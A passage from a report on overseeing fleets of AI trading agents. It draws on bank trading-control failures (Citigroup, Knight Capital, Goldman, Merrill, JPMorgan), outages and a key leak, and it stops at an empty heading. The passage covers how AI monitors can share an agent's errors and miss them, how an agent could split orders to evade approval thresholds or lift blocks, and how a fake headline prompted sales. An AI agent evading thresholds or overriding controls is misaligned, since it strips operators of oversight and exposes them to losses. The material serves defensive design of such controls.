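Other studies suggest why people approve so readily. Users interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit, fatigue or time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect. A trading prompt that reads "Buy 200 shares at $50" has the same weakness. A better prompt would also show that the order would bring the fleet to 96 per cent of its shared limit.

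### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trade at Citigroup's London business shows that warnings can fail even at a large bank with several teams watching. Two UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the trade in detail.

On a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

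The trader checked the size, but a price feed was down and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and one click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed them all. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price. A final confirmation box did show the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

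Citigroup's systems stopped most of the order in stages:

| What happened | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks refused the orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

An algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. It still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $1.7 million a second, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sale, an index of European shares was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales.

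None of the monitoring staff identified the problem in time. The desk that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. Within six seconds of the start of trading, there were 284 alerts for orders above $25 million, but the covering desk did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trading had stopped, and followed up four hours later.

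The mistake had gone unnoticed for about ten minutes when the trader found it by chance at 09:07, while checking a colleague's booking. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion, but the screen showed a short position of $800 million that was still growing. Cancelling the order took several attempts and more than three minutes, until 09:10:30.

A person made the original mistake, so the case provides little evidence of how often trading agents go wrong. It is strong evidence that people can fail to act on alarms, because the software generated nearly a thousand correct warnings and alerts and none led anyone to stop the trade. Knight Capital's staff had similarly left automated warning messages unread before the firm's losses in 2012.

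### Blocks instead of warnings

A hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped the Citigroup trade before the first sale. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, but Citigroup did not add one in London until 11 days after the incident.

A hard block works even when staff are tired, on leave or looking at the wrong field. But it also stops legitimate orders until someone approves an exception, which creates pressure to set the limit high. Citigroup's new limit was $4 billion, which would still allow an order nearly 70 times as large as the one the trader intended. The firm had also loosened a control on price moves from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident two years later. An operator that loosens a limit in an emergency should give the change an end date.

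In a fleet of agents, warnings are better kept for conditions that may be harmless, such as an agent placing no orders all morning.

### One alarm for each cause

One typing error at Citigroup triggered 711 warnings. A single message that the order was worth $444 billion would have been harder to miss than hundreds of warnings about individual stocks.

When crypto exchange A stops responding, every agent trading there might report missing prices, late fills and failed cancellations, while the gateway reports a lost connection. The control centre should combine these into one alarm that names the exchange, the agents affected and their total exposure. If the 72 false alarms a day came from six faults that each affected 12 agents, grouping them would leave six alarms to investigate.

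Alarms also need to be ranked by the money at risk. After a 2018 incident that cost Citigroup $2.7 million, the PRA found that the monitoring software had not ranked its alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence.

Grouping alarms can hide a second problem. If agent 7 develops its own fault during the outage at exchange A, its alarm might disappear into the group. The grouped alarm should therefore reappear whenever the exposure it covers grows or a new type of failure joins the group. Filtering alerts out is riskier still. At Citigroup, the second monitoring team's software removed nearly all the relevant alerts.

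### Approval only above a threshold

An operator can limit human approval to orders that are large or unusual. If ten agents together place 300 orders a day and each order takes a minute to review, reviewing them all takes five hours. If only 12 of those orders need approval, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this choice with 125 actions by coding agents. A model scored the risk of each action, and actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes for a set number of reviews, then became less reliable with each further review.

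| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in each case because the reviewer was already tired when some of the dangerous actions arrived. This follows from Turan's assumption about fatigue, which is not based on measurements of real reviewers, though Anthropic's test points in the same direction. The best shares are high partly because Turan chose difficult examples, in which about two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking. Most orders from a working trading agent are routine.

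An agent can easily get around a threshold on single orders, even by accident. If it splits a $50,000 purchase into ten orders of $5,000, none of them reaches a $10,000 threshold. The gateway should apply the threshold to the total exposure the agent has added since its last approval. It should also cancel any approval request that nobody answers within a few minutes, since the price may have moved by the time someone agrees.

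### Whether AI monitors share the agents' errors

A language model can review every order without getting tired. In a test by Anthropic, an AI reviewer blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. But an AI reviewer may misjudge the same situations as the agent it checks, especially if both run on the same model.

Suppose the agent and the monitor each make a mistake in 5 per cent of cases, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. When the agent is wrong, the chance that the monitor is wrong too is

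5% + r × 95%

| Correlation r | Agent's mistakes that the monitor misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 72% |

Begin and colleagues found the two higher values on quiz questions, about 0.4 for models from different families and 0.7 for copies of one model. A monitor with r = 0.7 would catch just over a quarter of the agent's mistakes, even though it is right 95 per cent of the time overall.

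In practice, the monitor may share fewer of the agent's mistakes, because it has a different task. It judges whether an order fits the instructions and limits, while the agent decides what to buy. Many dangerous computer commands can be recognised from the command itself, but a sale prompted by a fake headline looks reasonable to any reviewer that treats the headline as true. All three models that Wang and Saxena tested sold in response to one. It is not yet known how often a monitor would repeat a trading agent's mistakes.

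Operators can reduce the overlap by using a model from another family for the monitor and giving it different information, for example the venue's records and the agent's past orders, but not the news or the agent's reasoning. Ordinary software should still enforce numerical limits, because a fixed calculation isn't subject to a language model's misreadings. The monitor should be able to halt an agent but not approve an order the gateway has refused.

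In Yan's study, the model identified every excessive action, but people allowed nearly half of them. For clear violations, the gateway should act automatically when the monitor flags an order, and a person should review the halt afterwards.

### What people should still approve

Breeden considers it unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action an agent takes. The figures above support her view, at least for agents that trade many times a day. Someone who approves hundreds of orders soon stops reading them, and waiting for approval makes fast strategies impossible.

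Human approval is still useful when requests are rare. A retail customer whose only agent buys shares twice a week can read each request, which is a reasonable argument for Robinhood's default of asking first. People may also know things the agent doesn't, for example that the operator will need the cash next week. Even in Yan's study, people who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the excessive ones, all of which would have gone ahead without review.

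People also seem to take more care over larger decisions. According to Hyrax, users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of individual prompts. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference is some reason to have staff approve an agent's trading plan for the day, including its products, maximum exposure and conditions for stopping. The gateway can then enforce that plan on every order. Staff would also approve higher limits, new products and restarts after a halt.

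Experienced users appear to move towards this kind of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data suggesting that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This works only if they are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to test this, and rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. A control centre could add one fake request a day, such as a purchase ten times an agent's usual size, and set the gateway never to send it. A daily test would give an operator 30 chances a month to check whether staff are reading the requests, compared with about three if the operator relied on real incidents that happen every ten days.

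## Trading firms whose central controls failed

Regulators found faults in the central controls themselves at Knight Capital, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and JPMorgan, whereas at Citigroup the warnings were correct but people didn't act on them. Knight's position limit was not linked to its order system. A Goldman employee lifted a block that was working. Merrill set limits so high that they stopped almost nothing, and JPMorgan's surveillance system received less than 1 per cent of the order messages from one exchange. All four firms settled, so no court tested the regulators' findings.

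### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It was the last program an order passed through before it left the firm, which is where an order gateway belongs.

The fault began nine years earlier, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In 2003 Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still stopped.

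In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The same setting therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the eighth server would buy them and then keep buying.

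The order gives few exact times for the day itself, but it identifies several points at which Knight could have prevented or limited the loss:

| When | What happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved Power Peg's counter | A test of the old code |
| From 27 July 2012 | The technician missed one server | A check by a second person |
| 1 August, about 8:01 | An internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the emails as an alarm |
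| 9:30 | The market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping, and senior staff noticed a large position building up | A limit that stopped the router automatically |
| Between 9:30 and about 10:15 | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault | A rule to disconnect the router before repairing it |
| About 10:15 | Knight stopped sending the orders | |

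The system sent 97 of the emails before the market opened, about one a minute. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Even someone who read them might not have recognised the feature named in them, which Knight had not used since 2003.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of $3.15 billion in 74 others. A screen that showed only the net position would have displayed $350 million, about a twentieth of the $6.65 billion total. Knight lost more than $460 million.

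The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

### The $2 million limit at Knight

The surplus trades went into an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million, counting long and short positions together. The limit was not connected to the router, so the router kept trading past it, and the final position was $6.65 billion.

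If the position grew at an even pace, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit almost immediately. An automatic stop that took ten seconds would have left Knight with about $25 million of unwanted positions. Knight lost about 7 per cent on its actual positions, and at that rate it would have lost less than $2 million. Knight might have needed a higher limit for busy days, but even an automatic stop set at $100 million would have halted the router within a minute.

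Knight relied instead on staff watching a screen that showed positions only after trades had taken place and raised no alarms. The screen didn't show position limits, so staff had to know that this account's limit was $2 million. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the position came from.

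Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the 212 customer orders were legitimate and passed, and the fault arose after those checks. Another part of the system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Comparing the number of shares going into the router with the number coming out would have exposed the surplus, but Knight had no such control. An order gateway needs the same comparison if any program behind it can split, repeat or change an order.

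One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when they broke their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not applied a similar control to the router or to the firm as a whole.

### A repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This left the old Power Peg code on all eight servers, and customer orders still carried the setting that activated it.

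The SEC's order does not give the time of this repair or the share of the loss that followed it. The case for disconnecting the router first doesn't depend on that figure, because with the router disconnected, a wrong guess about the cause would have wasted time but produced no more trades.

Knight had missed an earlier warning too. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data to generate live prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Similarly, its compliance review focused on confirming that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

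According to the SEC, a second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Connecting the account limit to the router would probably have been the better change, because it would also have caught faults with other causes.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying most of the findings. The case was the first the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send to exchanges.

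### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Goldman's automatic control stopped its faulty orders, but an employee let them continue. The firm traded options electronically with clients, and its system held "contingent orders" that were not supposed to be live. According to Advisen, an insurance news service, a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1.

SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* reports that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders in less than an hour. They were for options on shares and funds whose ticker symbols began with the letters I to K, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

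Option prices range from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, so a uniform price of $1 was badly wrong for many options. If Goldman sold an option worth $6 for $1 a share, it would lose $5 a share, or $500 on a standard contract for 100 shares.

Goldman had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options messages when the rate went above a set level. They worked that morning, but the SEC found that an employee lifted several of the blocks. According to SEC Actions, the employee did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

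The employee may have thought the blocks were a nuisance. A limit on message rates can trip on a busy but normal morning, and it does not show what is wrong with the orders. Goldman had policies on these blocks but had not properly communicated them to staff, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Goldman Sachs Neither Admits Nor Denies, to Pay $7 Million*.

Two other controls could have caught the orders. Goldman checked prices, but it allowed a much wider range before the market opened than during the day. According to the SEC, the daytime range would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders. Goldman also compared its use of capital with a limit, but Advisen reports that the firm did this only every 30 minutes and had no automatic shut-off, so most of the damage could happen between two checks.

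Goldman lost $38 million. The Star, citing the SEC, reports that the firm could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. The exchanges' rules on obvious errors therefore saved the firm more than 90 per cent of the potential loss. An operator cannot count on similar help everywhere. On a blockchain, for example, a completed trade is usually final.

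The most useful change would have been to require a second person to look at the blocked orders before anyone lifted a block. Even a small sample would have shown options on different companies, all priced at $1. An operator can have the gateway display five randomly chosen blocked orders beside the button that lifts the block. If the same block trips again within an hour, the gateway can keep it in place until the risk officer has found the cause.

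### Merrill Lynch, late 2012 to mid-2014

A control can also be switched on and properly connected but still almost useless. Merrill Lynch sent orders through a central platform that checked the number of shares, the dollar value, the price and whether the order was a duplicate, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. An order that failed any of these checks could not go to the market.

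Merrill Lynch's limits on order size were far above normal trading volumes. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a stock that typically traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill would accept a single order for up to 5 million shares of it, about three months of typical trading.

The SEC found that Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions in less than two years. InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* (2016) lists falls of 99 per cent in the shares of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys. Google's shares dropped almost 3 per cent in less than a second, too fast for a person to react. But after any of these disruptions, staff could have compared the order with the limit that had let it through. The SEC criticised Merrill for failing to evaluate its controls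 adequately despite "multiple red flags".

A sell order can cause such a fall if it is larger than the demand near the current price. Suppose a share trades at $50. Buyers have orders for 4,500 shares at $48 or more and another 1,500 between $40 and $48, and the only other orders offer one cent. An order to sell 4,000 shares would get at least $48 each. An order to sell 10,000 with no minimum price would use up all the higher offers and sell the last 4,000 shares for a cent each.

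Merrill could have based the limit for each stock on its usual trading volume. This table compares the flat limit with one set at 5 per cent of a day's volume:

| Normal daily volume | What a limit of 5 million shares allows | Limit at 5% of daily volume |
|---|---|---|
| 79,000 shares | 63 days of trading in one order | 3,950 shares |
| 1 million shares | 5 days of trading in one order | 50,000 shares |
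| 50 million shares | A tenth of one day's trading | 2.5 million shares |

No fixed share limit suits all three stocks. A limit low enough for the smallest would block ordinary orders in the largest, and firms usually respond by raising it for every stock. A limit based on trading volume avoids this problem but can be too high at quiet times of day, so the gateway also needs a price check.

Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million. *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* reports a separate penalty over the same kind of controls. The exchanges found inadequate controls at various times between July 2011 and October 2014, according to Markets Media. Merrill's limits could therefore have passed a review that covered only whether each check was switched on.

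### JPMorgan, 2014 to 2023

JPMorgan's case concerns surveillance, which means checking records of orders and trades for market abuse, not blocking orders. One such abuse is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they plan to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand.

Around 2014 JPMorgan began using an outside company's system to monitor its futures trading. The bank failed to set up some of the data feeds from exchanges correctly, according to *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), an order from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. On one US exchange, billions of order messages, more than 99 per cent of those from 2014 to 2021, never reached the system. Gaps of varying size affected at least 30 venues worldwide.

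Missing data can make an exchange look free of misconduct. A surveillance system that receives only 100 of an exchange's 10,000 messages will probably raise few or no alerts, as it would if everyone there had behaved well. Spoofing is especially easy to miss because it shows up as a pattern across many orders.

JPMorgan compared some of its surveillance data with other records every quarter to check that nothing was missing. It left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges because it regarded them as a "golden source" that needed no testing. JPMorgan had not confirmed that it was receiving all of the exchanges' records, though the records themselves may well have been accurate. Including these feeds in the quarterly check would have given the bank more than 25 chances to find the gap.

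In September 2020, JPMorgan settled earlier spoofing charges and told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. JPMorgan says it did not know at the time about the gaps in this monitoring. The number of exchanges monitored does not show how much of each exchange's trading the systems receive.

JPMorgan discovered the problem in June 2021 while adding another exchange, and says it had fixed the gaps by 2023. The problem had lasted about seven years on the worst-affected exchange. The bank told the CFTC that most of the missed messages there came from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets clients trade on an exchange through a broker's membership. An operator has a similar weak point if some agents connect straight to a broker and the control centre builds its records only from the gateway.

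The CFTC's order reports no trading loss. It required JPMorgan to review the affected trading for misconduct that the gaps may have hidden. The bank admitted the facts about the gaps and their causes.

The penalties totalled $448.2 million, much more than in the other three cases. OCC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A*, an order from a US banking regulator, imposed $250 million and criticised the bank's governance of the venues where it traded. The Federal Reserve added $98.2 million, and the CFTC imposed $200 million but credited $100 million of the other payments towards that amount.

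Johnson (2024) stressed in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that a firm remains responsible when it relies on another company's software for surveillance. The same caution applies to an operator who buys a ready-made control centre and assumes that its connections are complete.

When the CFTC (2024) announced the settlement, its enforcement director told firms to test that complete data from exchanges reach their surveillance systems. An operator can do this by comparing totals. Suppose exchange B's statement for the month lists 18,000 orders from agents 9 and 10, while the control centre has records of 140. The difference reveals the broken feed even if all 140 records are correct. The statement should come from the exchange's website or billing department, because a second copy of the same feed could have the same gap.

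The OCC also required JPMorgan to obtain its non-objection before adding trading venues. PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade* reports that the OCC lifted that order on 30 March 2026. An operator could adopt a similar rule by withholding the trading key for a new venue until a test order has appeared correctly in the control centre.

### Which faults would recur with language-model agents

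Regulators mostly publish cases serious enough to punish, so firms that caught similar faults in time or never found them do not appear. The four cases therefore show how central controls can fail but not how often each fault occurs.

| Fault | Case | How long it lasted | Loss and penalties | Change that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control not connected | Knight Capital | About 45 minutes, after 89 minutes of error emails | More than $460 million lost, $12 million penalty | Let the account limit stop the router |
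| Control overridden | Goldman Sachs | Less than an hour | $38 million lost, $7 million penalty | Have a second person inspect blocked orders |
| Control too loose | Merrill Lynch | At least 15 disruptions from late 2012 to mid-2014 | $15.5 million in penalties | Base limits on each stock's usual volume |
| Control without the data | JPMorgan | About seven years before discovery | $448.2 million in penalties | Compare the exchange's totals with the data received |

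All four faults could recur with language-model agents, because none of them depended on how a program chose its trades. Published agents already have one of these faults, the disconnected limit. The stop-loss that Wang and Saxena found in FinAgent, like Knight's $2 million limit, is written down but cannot stop an order.

The override could become more dangerous if agents had access to it. At Goldman, a person had to lift each block, but an agent could lift each one within seconds. This is another reason to keep such controls under a login that no agent can use.

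A single cap that covers many products is likely to be too loose for some of them. Under a cap of $5,000 per trade, the largest allowed trade is tiny in the bitcoin market but could move the price of a token with $20,000 in daily trading volume. An agent that can choose among thousands of tokens needs a cap for each one, or a list of the few it may trade.

The cause of Knight's fault is more specific to older systems. Staff installed software server by server, and unused code stayed in place for nine years. Many operators now use tools that install the same version everywhere and report any machine that differs. A fleet of agents can still develop a similar mismatch if one agent keeps its old instructions when the others receive new ones, or if a supplier updates the model behind only some of them. The control centre should therefore display the version of the code, instructions and model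 that each agent is using.

Knight's speed would be harder to repeat with an agent that consults a language model before every trade. If each decision takes four minutes, the agent could make only about 11 in 45 minutes. But if the model writes a trading program and lets it run, that program can trade as fast as Knight's router did.

Knight's test data in 2011 and Goldman's contingent orders were both harmless until software processed them as real. Developers of trading agents face the same risk. They commonly test an agent with simulated money first, and a single setting may be all that separates the test from live trading. It is safer to give the test agent a key that works only on a practice account, so that the venue will reject its orders if someone changes the setting by mistake.

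## When the control centre is cut off or taken over

Knight, Goldman, Merrill and JPMorgan could all still reach their own systems when their controls failed. A control centre can also lose its connection to a venue, lose the data it works from, or fall under an intruder's control. Centralisation makes each of these failures worse. An intruder who breaks into a single gateway holding the keys for ten agents can misuse all of them, whereas he would have to break in ten times if the agents had separate keys on separate machines.

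### Two exchanges out of contact

Suppose the operator has placed a local gateway beside each of the two crypto exchanges, so that agents 7 to 10 don't have to wait for the central one. Each local gateway holds the keys for its own exchange and a stored limit of $150,000 on bitcoin exposure. At 14:00 the control centre loses its connection to both exchanges and both local gateways. The four agents run beside the local gateways, so they keep trading.

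| Time | Bitcoin that agents 7 to 10 hold | What the control centre displays |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | $160,000, with $80,000 of open orders to buy | The same |
| 14:04 | $240,000, after a dip in the price fills the open orders | $160,000 |
| 14:07 | $280,000, after agents 8 and 10 each buy $20,000 more | $160,000 |

After subtracting the $90,000 of bitcoin futures that agent 6 has sold against these holdings, the screen shows a net stake of $70,000, but the real one is $190,000. If bitcoin then fell 5 per cent, the operator would lose $9,500 instead of the $3,500 staff would expect.

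The agents could equally have sold everything, which would leave agent 6's futures as an unhedged bet on a falling price. Staff know only that the net stake is somewhere between minus $90,000 and plus $210,000. If they assumed the highest figure and sold another $210,000 of futures, they could end up $300,000 short. It is better to check the positions first by another route, such as the exchanges' websites on a mobile phone. Until someone does, the central gateway should count the full $300,000 against the shared limit and stop agent 6 from changing its hedge.

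### Fail closed or fail open

A local gateway that fails closed blocks orders when it cannot reach the control centre, while one that fails open lets them through. Failing closed costs the operator whatever the agents would have earned during the outage. Suppose the connection fails 20 times a year for ten minutes each time, and agents 7 to 10 together earn $200 a day. The halts would total 200 minutes a year and cost about $28.

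Failing open costs nothing on most days. But if agent 9's earlier fault, which lost $25 a second, recurred during one of those outages, the operator could lose $15,000 before anyone reached the agent. Failing closed is therefore cheaper if the chance of this happening is more than about one in 500 a year. The outage and the fault are also not fully independent, because a network fault that cuts off the control centre can leave an agent with late or missing prices.

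A halt does more harm when the agents hold positions that need managing. The local gateways can limit this harm by blocking purchases and cancelling open buy orders while still allowing some sales. With a net stake of $70,000, the operator could let the agents sell up to $35,000 at each of the two exchanges. Even if they used the whole allowance, the net stake would not fall below zero.

Failing open is sometimes the right choice for other kinds of system. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. Its *Code Orange* (2025) describes an outage of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, when the company's bot-detection software could not read a faulty file and the network dropped visitors' traffic by default. Cloudflare has since changed its procedures so that the software keeps its last valid settings or, if it has none, lets the traffic through. That suits a website,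 because a few unwanted bots do less harm than two hours offline, but a trading operator can lose more from a few unchecked orders than from a whole day without trading.

### Limits that expire

A local gateway can also keep using its last valid settings for a limited time when cut off from the control centre. Suppose the control centre sends each gateway a new permission every ten seconds, and each permission lasts 60 seconds. A brief network fault doesn't interrupt trading, but after 60 seconds without a renewal, the gateway blocks purchases and cancels open orders.

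In the outage above, this would have happened at about 14:01, before the $80,000 of orders filled. Even without contact, staff would have known that the agents could buy nothing more. Agent 9's fault would have cost at most about $1,500. A 15-second permission would cut that to $375 but would halt the agents during many harmless network delays. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular similarly recommends giving AI agents in general credentials that expire after a set time.

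The local gateway should answer each permission with the number of its latest fill and its total position. A heartbeat signal alone shows that the connection works, but the control centre's data may still be incomplete. If the local gateway reports fill number 5,210 and the control centre's record ends at 5,180, the record is missing 30 fills. Timed cancels at the exchange cover the remaining case, a failure of the local gateway itself.

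Commands can also arrive late. If staff raised agent 7's limit just before the connection failed, the message might reach the local gateway an hour later, when the higher limit no longer made sense. The local gateway should discard old commands that loosen a control, but obey a stop command however late it arrives.

### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic it serves (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had sent a change to a security tool across its whole network at once, and it said that an attack was not the cause.

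Indian markets were open at the time. Zerodha's *Issue with order placement (NSE, BSE, MCX)* (2025) reports that the public could not reach the trading platforms of most major Indian brokers, including Zerodha's, from 14:26 to 14:42. Business Today (2025) lists the AI services Claude and Perplexity among the others affected.

Suppose agents 3, 4, 8 and 10 and the control centre's AI monitor had run on Claude that afternoon, and the stock broker's website had relied on Cloudflare. The four agents might have stopped making decisions, the monitor might have stopped reviewing orders, and staff could have had trouble logging in to the broker. Rule-based agents with a direct connection to their venue would have carried on. One supplier's mistake could have removed both the monitor and the broker's website, which the operator would have thought of as separate safeguards.

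An operator can look for such overlaps by listing what stops working when each supplier fails:

| Supplier that fails | Effect on the agents | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Agents 3, 4, 8 and 10 make no decisions | An AI monitor on the same model stops reviewing orders |
| Cloud company that hosts everything | All ten stop, but their open orders stay live | The screens, alarms and stop button all disappear |
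| Network service in front of a broker | Agents at that broker may lose contact | Staff may be unable to log in to the broker's website |
| Email or login service | None | Staff cannot receive login codes |

The last row shows the most dangerous case, because the agents trade normally while staff are locked out. The Straits Times' *Microsoft outage gums up markets, forces traders to use phones* reports that a portfolio manager at the hedge fund Blue Edge Advisors struggled to reach some trading platforms during the outage because the platforms required authentication by email.

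If the AI monitor stops responding, the gateway should not treat the lack of a response as approval. It could reject orders from the language-model agents and let the rule-based agents keep trading within lower limits.

Using several venues doesn't always spread the risk of losing contact. Fortune (2025) reported that an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 interrupted both Coinbase and Robinhood. An operator with agents at those two companies could have lost contact with both.

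### Coinbase, 7 May 2026

A longer outage hit Coinbase about a month before it opened to customers' agents. Cooling units failed in one Amazon data hall in Virginia, and the servers there shut down to avoid overheating. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) gives the sequence in US Eastern time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:20 pm | The cooling units failed |
| 7:48 pm | Nearly all trading halted |
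| 9:29 pm | Three of the five servers that match orders went down |
| 12:06 am | Engineers got enough matching servers running again |
| 2:25 am | Customers could begin cancelling open orders |
| 3:49 am | Full trading resumed on the exchange |
| 5:30 am | Trading returned to the website and app, with some faults |

Coinbase's matching system needs three of its five servers to agree. If the servers split into two groups that lose contact, only one group can contain three, so the two groups can't both match the same orders. Coinbase kept all five servers in one building to make trading fast, and had no automatic way to move the system elsewhere.

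An operator with a backup gateway needs a similar rule. If the two gateways lost contact, each might treat the other as failed, and both could grant the same $100,000 of spare capacity. A small third machine can settle this with a vote, so that a gateway grants new capacity only while it can reach at least one of the other two. The three machines should be in different buildings. This adds a few milliseconds, which would matter to an exchange but not to agents that take minutes to decide.

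Coinbase had enough matching servers running by 12:06 but did not open the market for almost four more hours. Much of this delay came from a second fault, in an Amazon service that passes data between Coinbase's programs. The service should have switched to its working servers automatically, but it did not, and it gave no warning. An operator's control centre could similarly be running and connected while its position records had stopped updating.

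The order in which services returned also matters. Customers had 84 minutes in the middle of the night to cancel old orders before full trading resumed. An operator who missed this period could have bought bitcoin at a price an agent had chosen the previous evening. Programs connected directly to the exchange could then trade, but staff who relied on the website had to wait another 101 minutes. When a venue comes back, the gateway should therefore keep its block in place until staff can log in themselves.

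### The leak of trading keys at 3Commas

3Commas runs trading bots for customers, who give it keys to their accounts at crypto exchanges. In December 2022 an anonymous user published 100,000 of these keys. A group of traders had already reported losses of about $22 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022).

3Commas' *Notice on API data disclosure incident*, signed by its chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, confirms that outsiders had obtained customers' keys and the associated secrets and passphrases. It gives no total for the losses. The company learned of the hacker's claim from a public post, then asked Binance, KuCoin and the other exchanges to revoke every key connected to its service.

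3Commas said that attacks on customers' exchange accounts had begun in October. At first the company suggested that phishing, malware or similar activity was the most likely cause, because its internal investigations had found no proof of a breach. At least eight weeks passed between the first attacks and the request to revoke all the keys. Revoking them in October would have stopped every customer's bots on incomplete evidence, a hard decision for a company with thousands of customers. An operator with ten keys can replace them all in about an hour, and should do so after the first trade that nobody can explain.

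3Commas also introduced a system in November that restricted access to the keys. Restricting access protects keys from later theft, but copies that were already stolen keep working until the keys are replaced.

Like 3Commas, an operator's gateway holds many keys in one place, though on a smaller scale. Separate local gateways limit the damage from a break-in. If the gateway beside crypto exchange A holds only that exchange's keys, a thief who breaks into it can reach the $200,000 deposited at the exchange, but not the other $800,000.

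### The takeover of aixbt's dashboard

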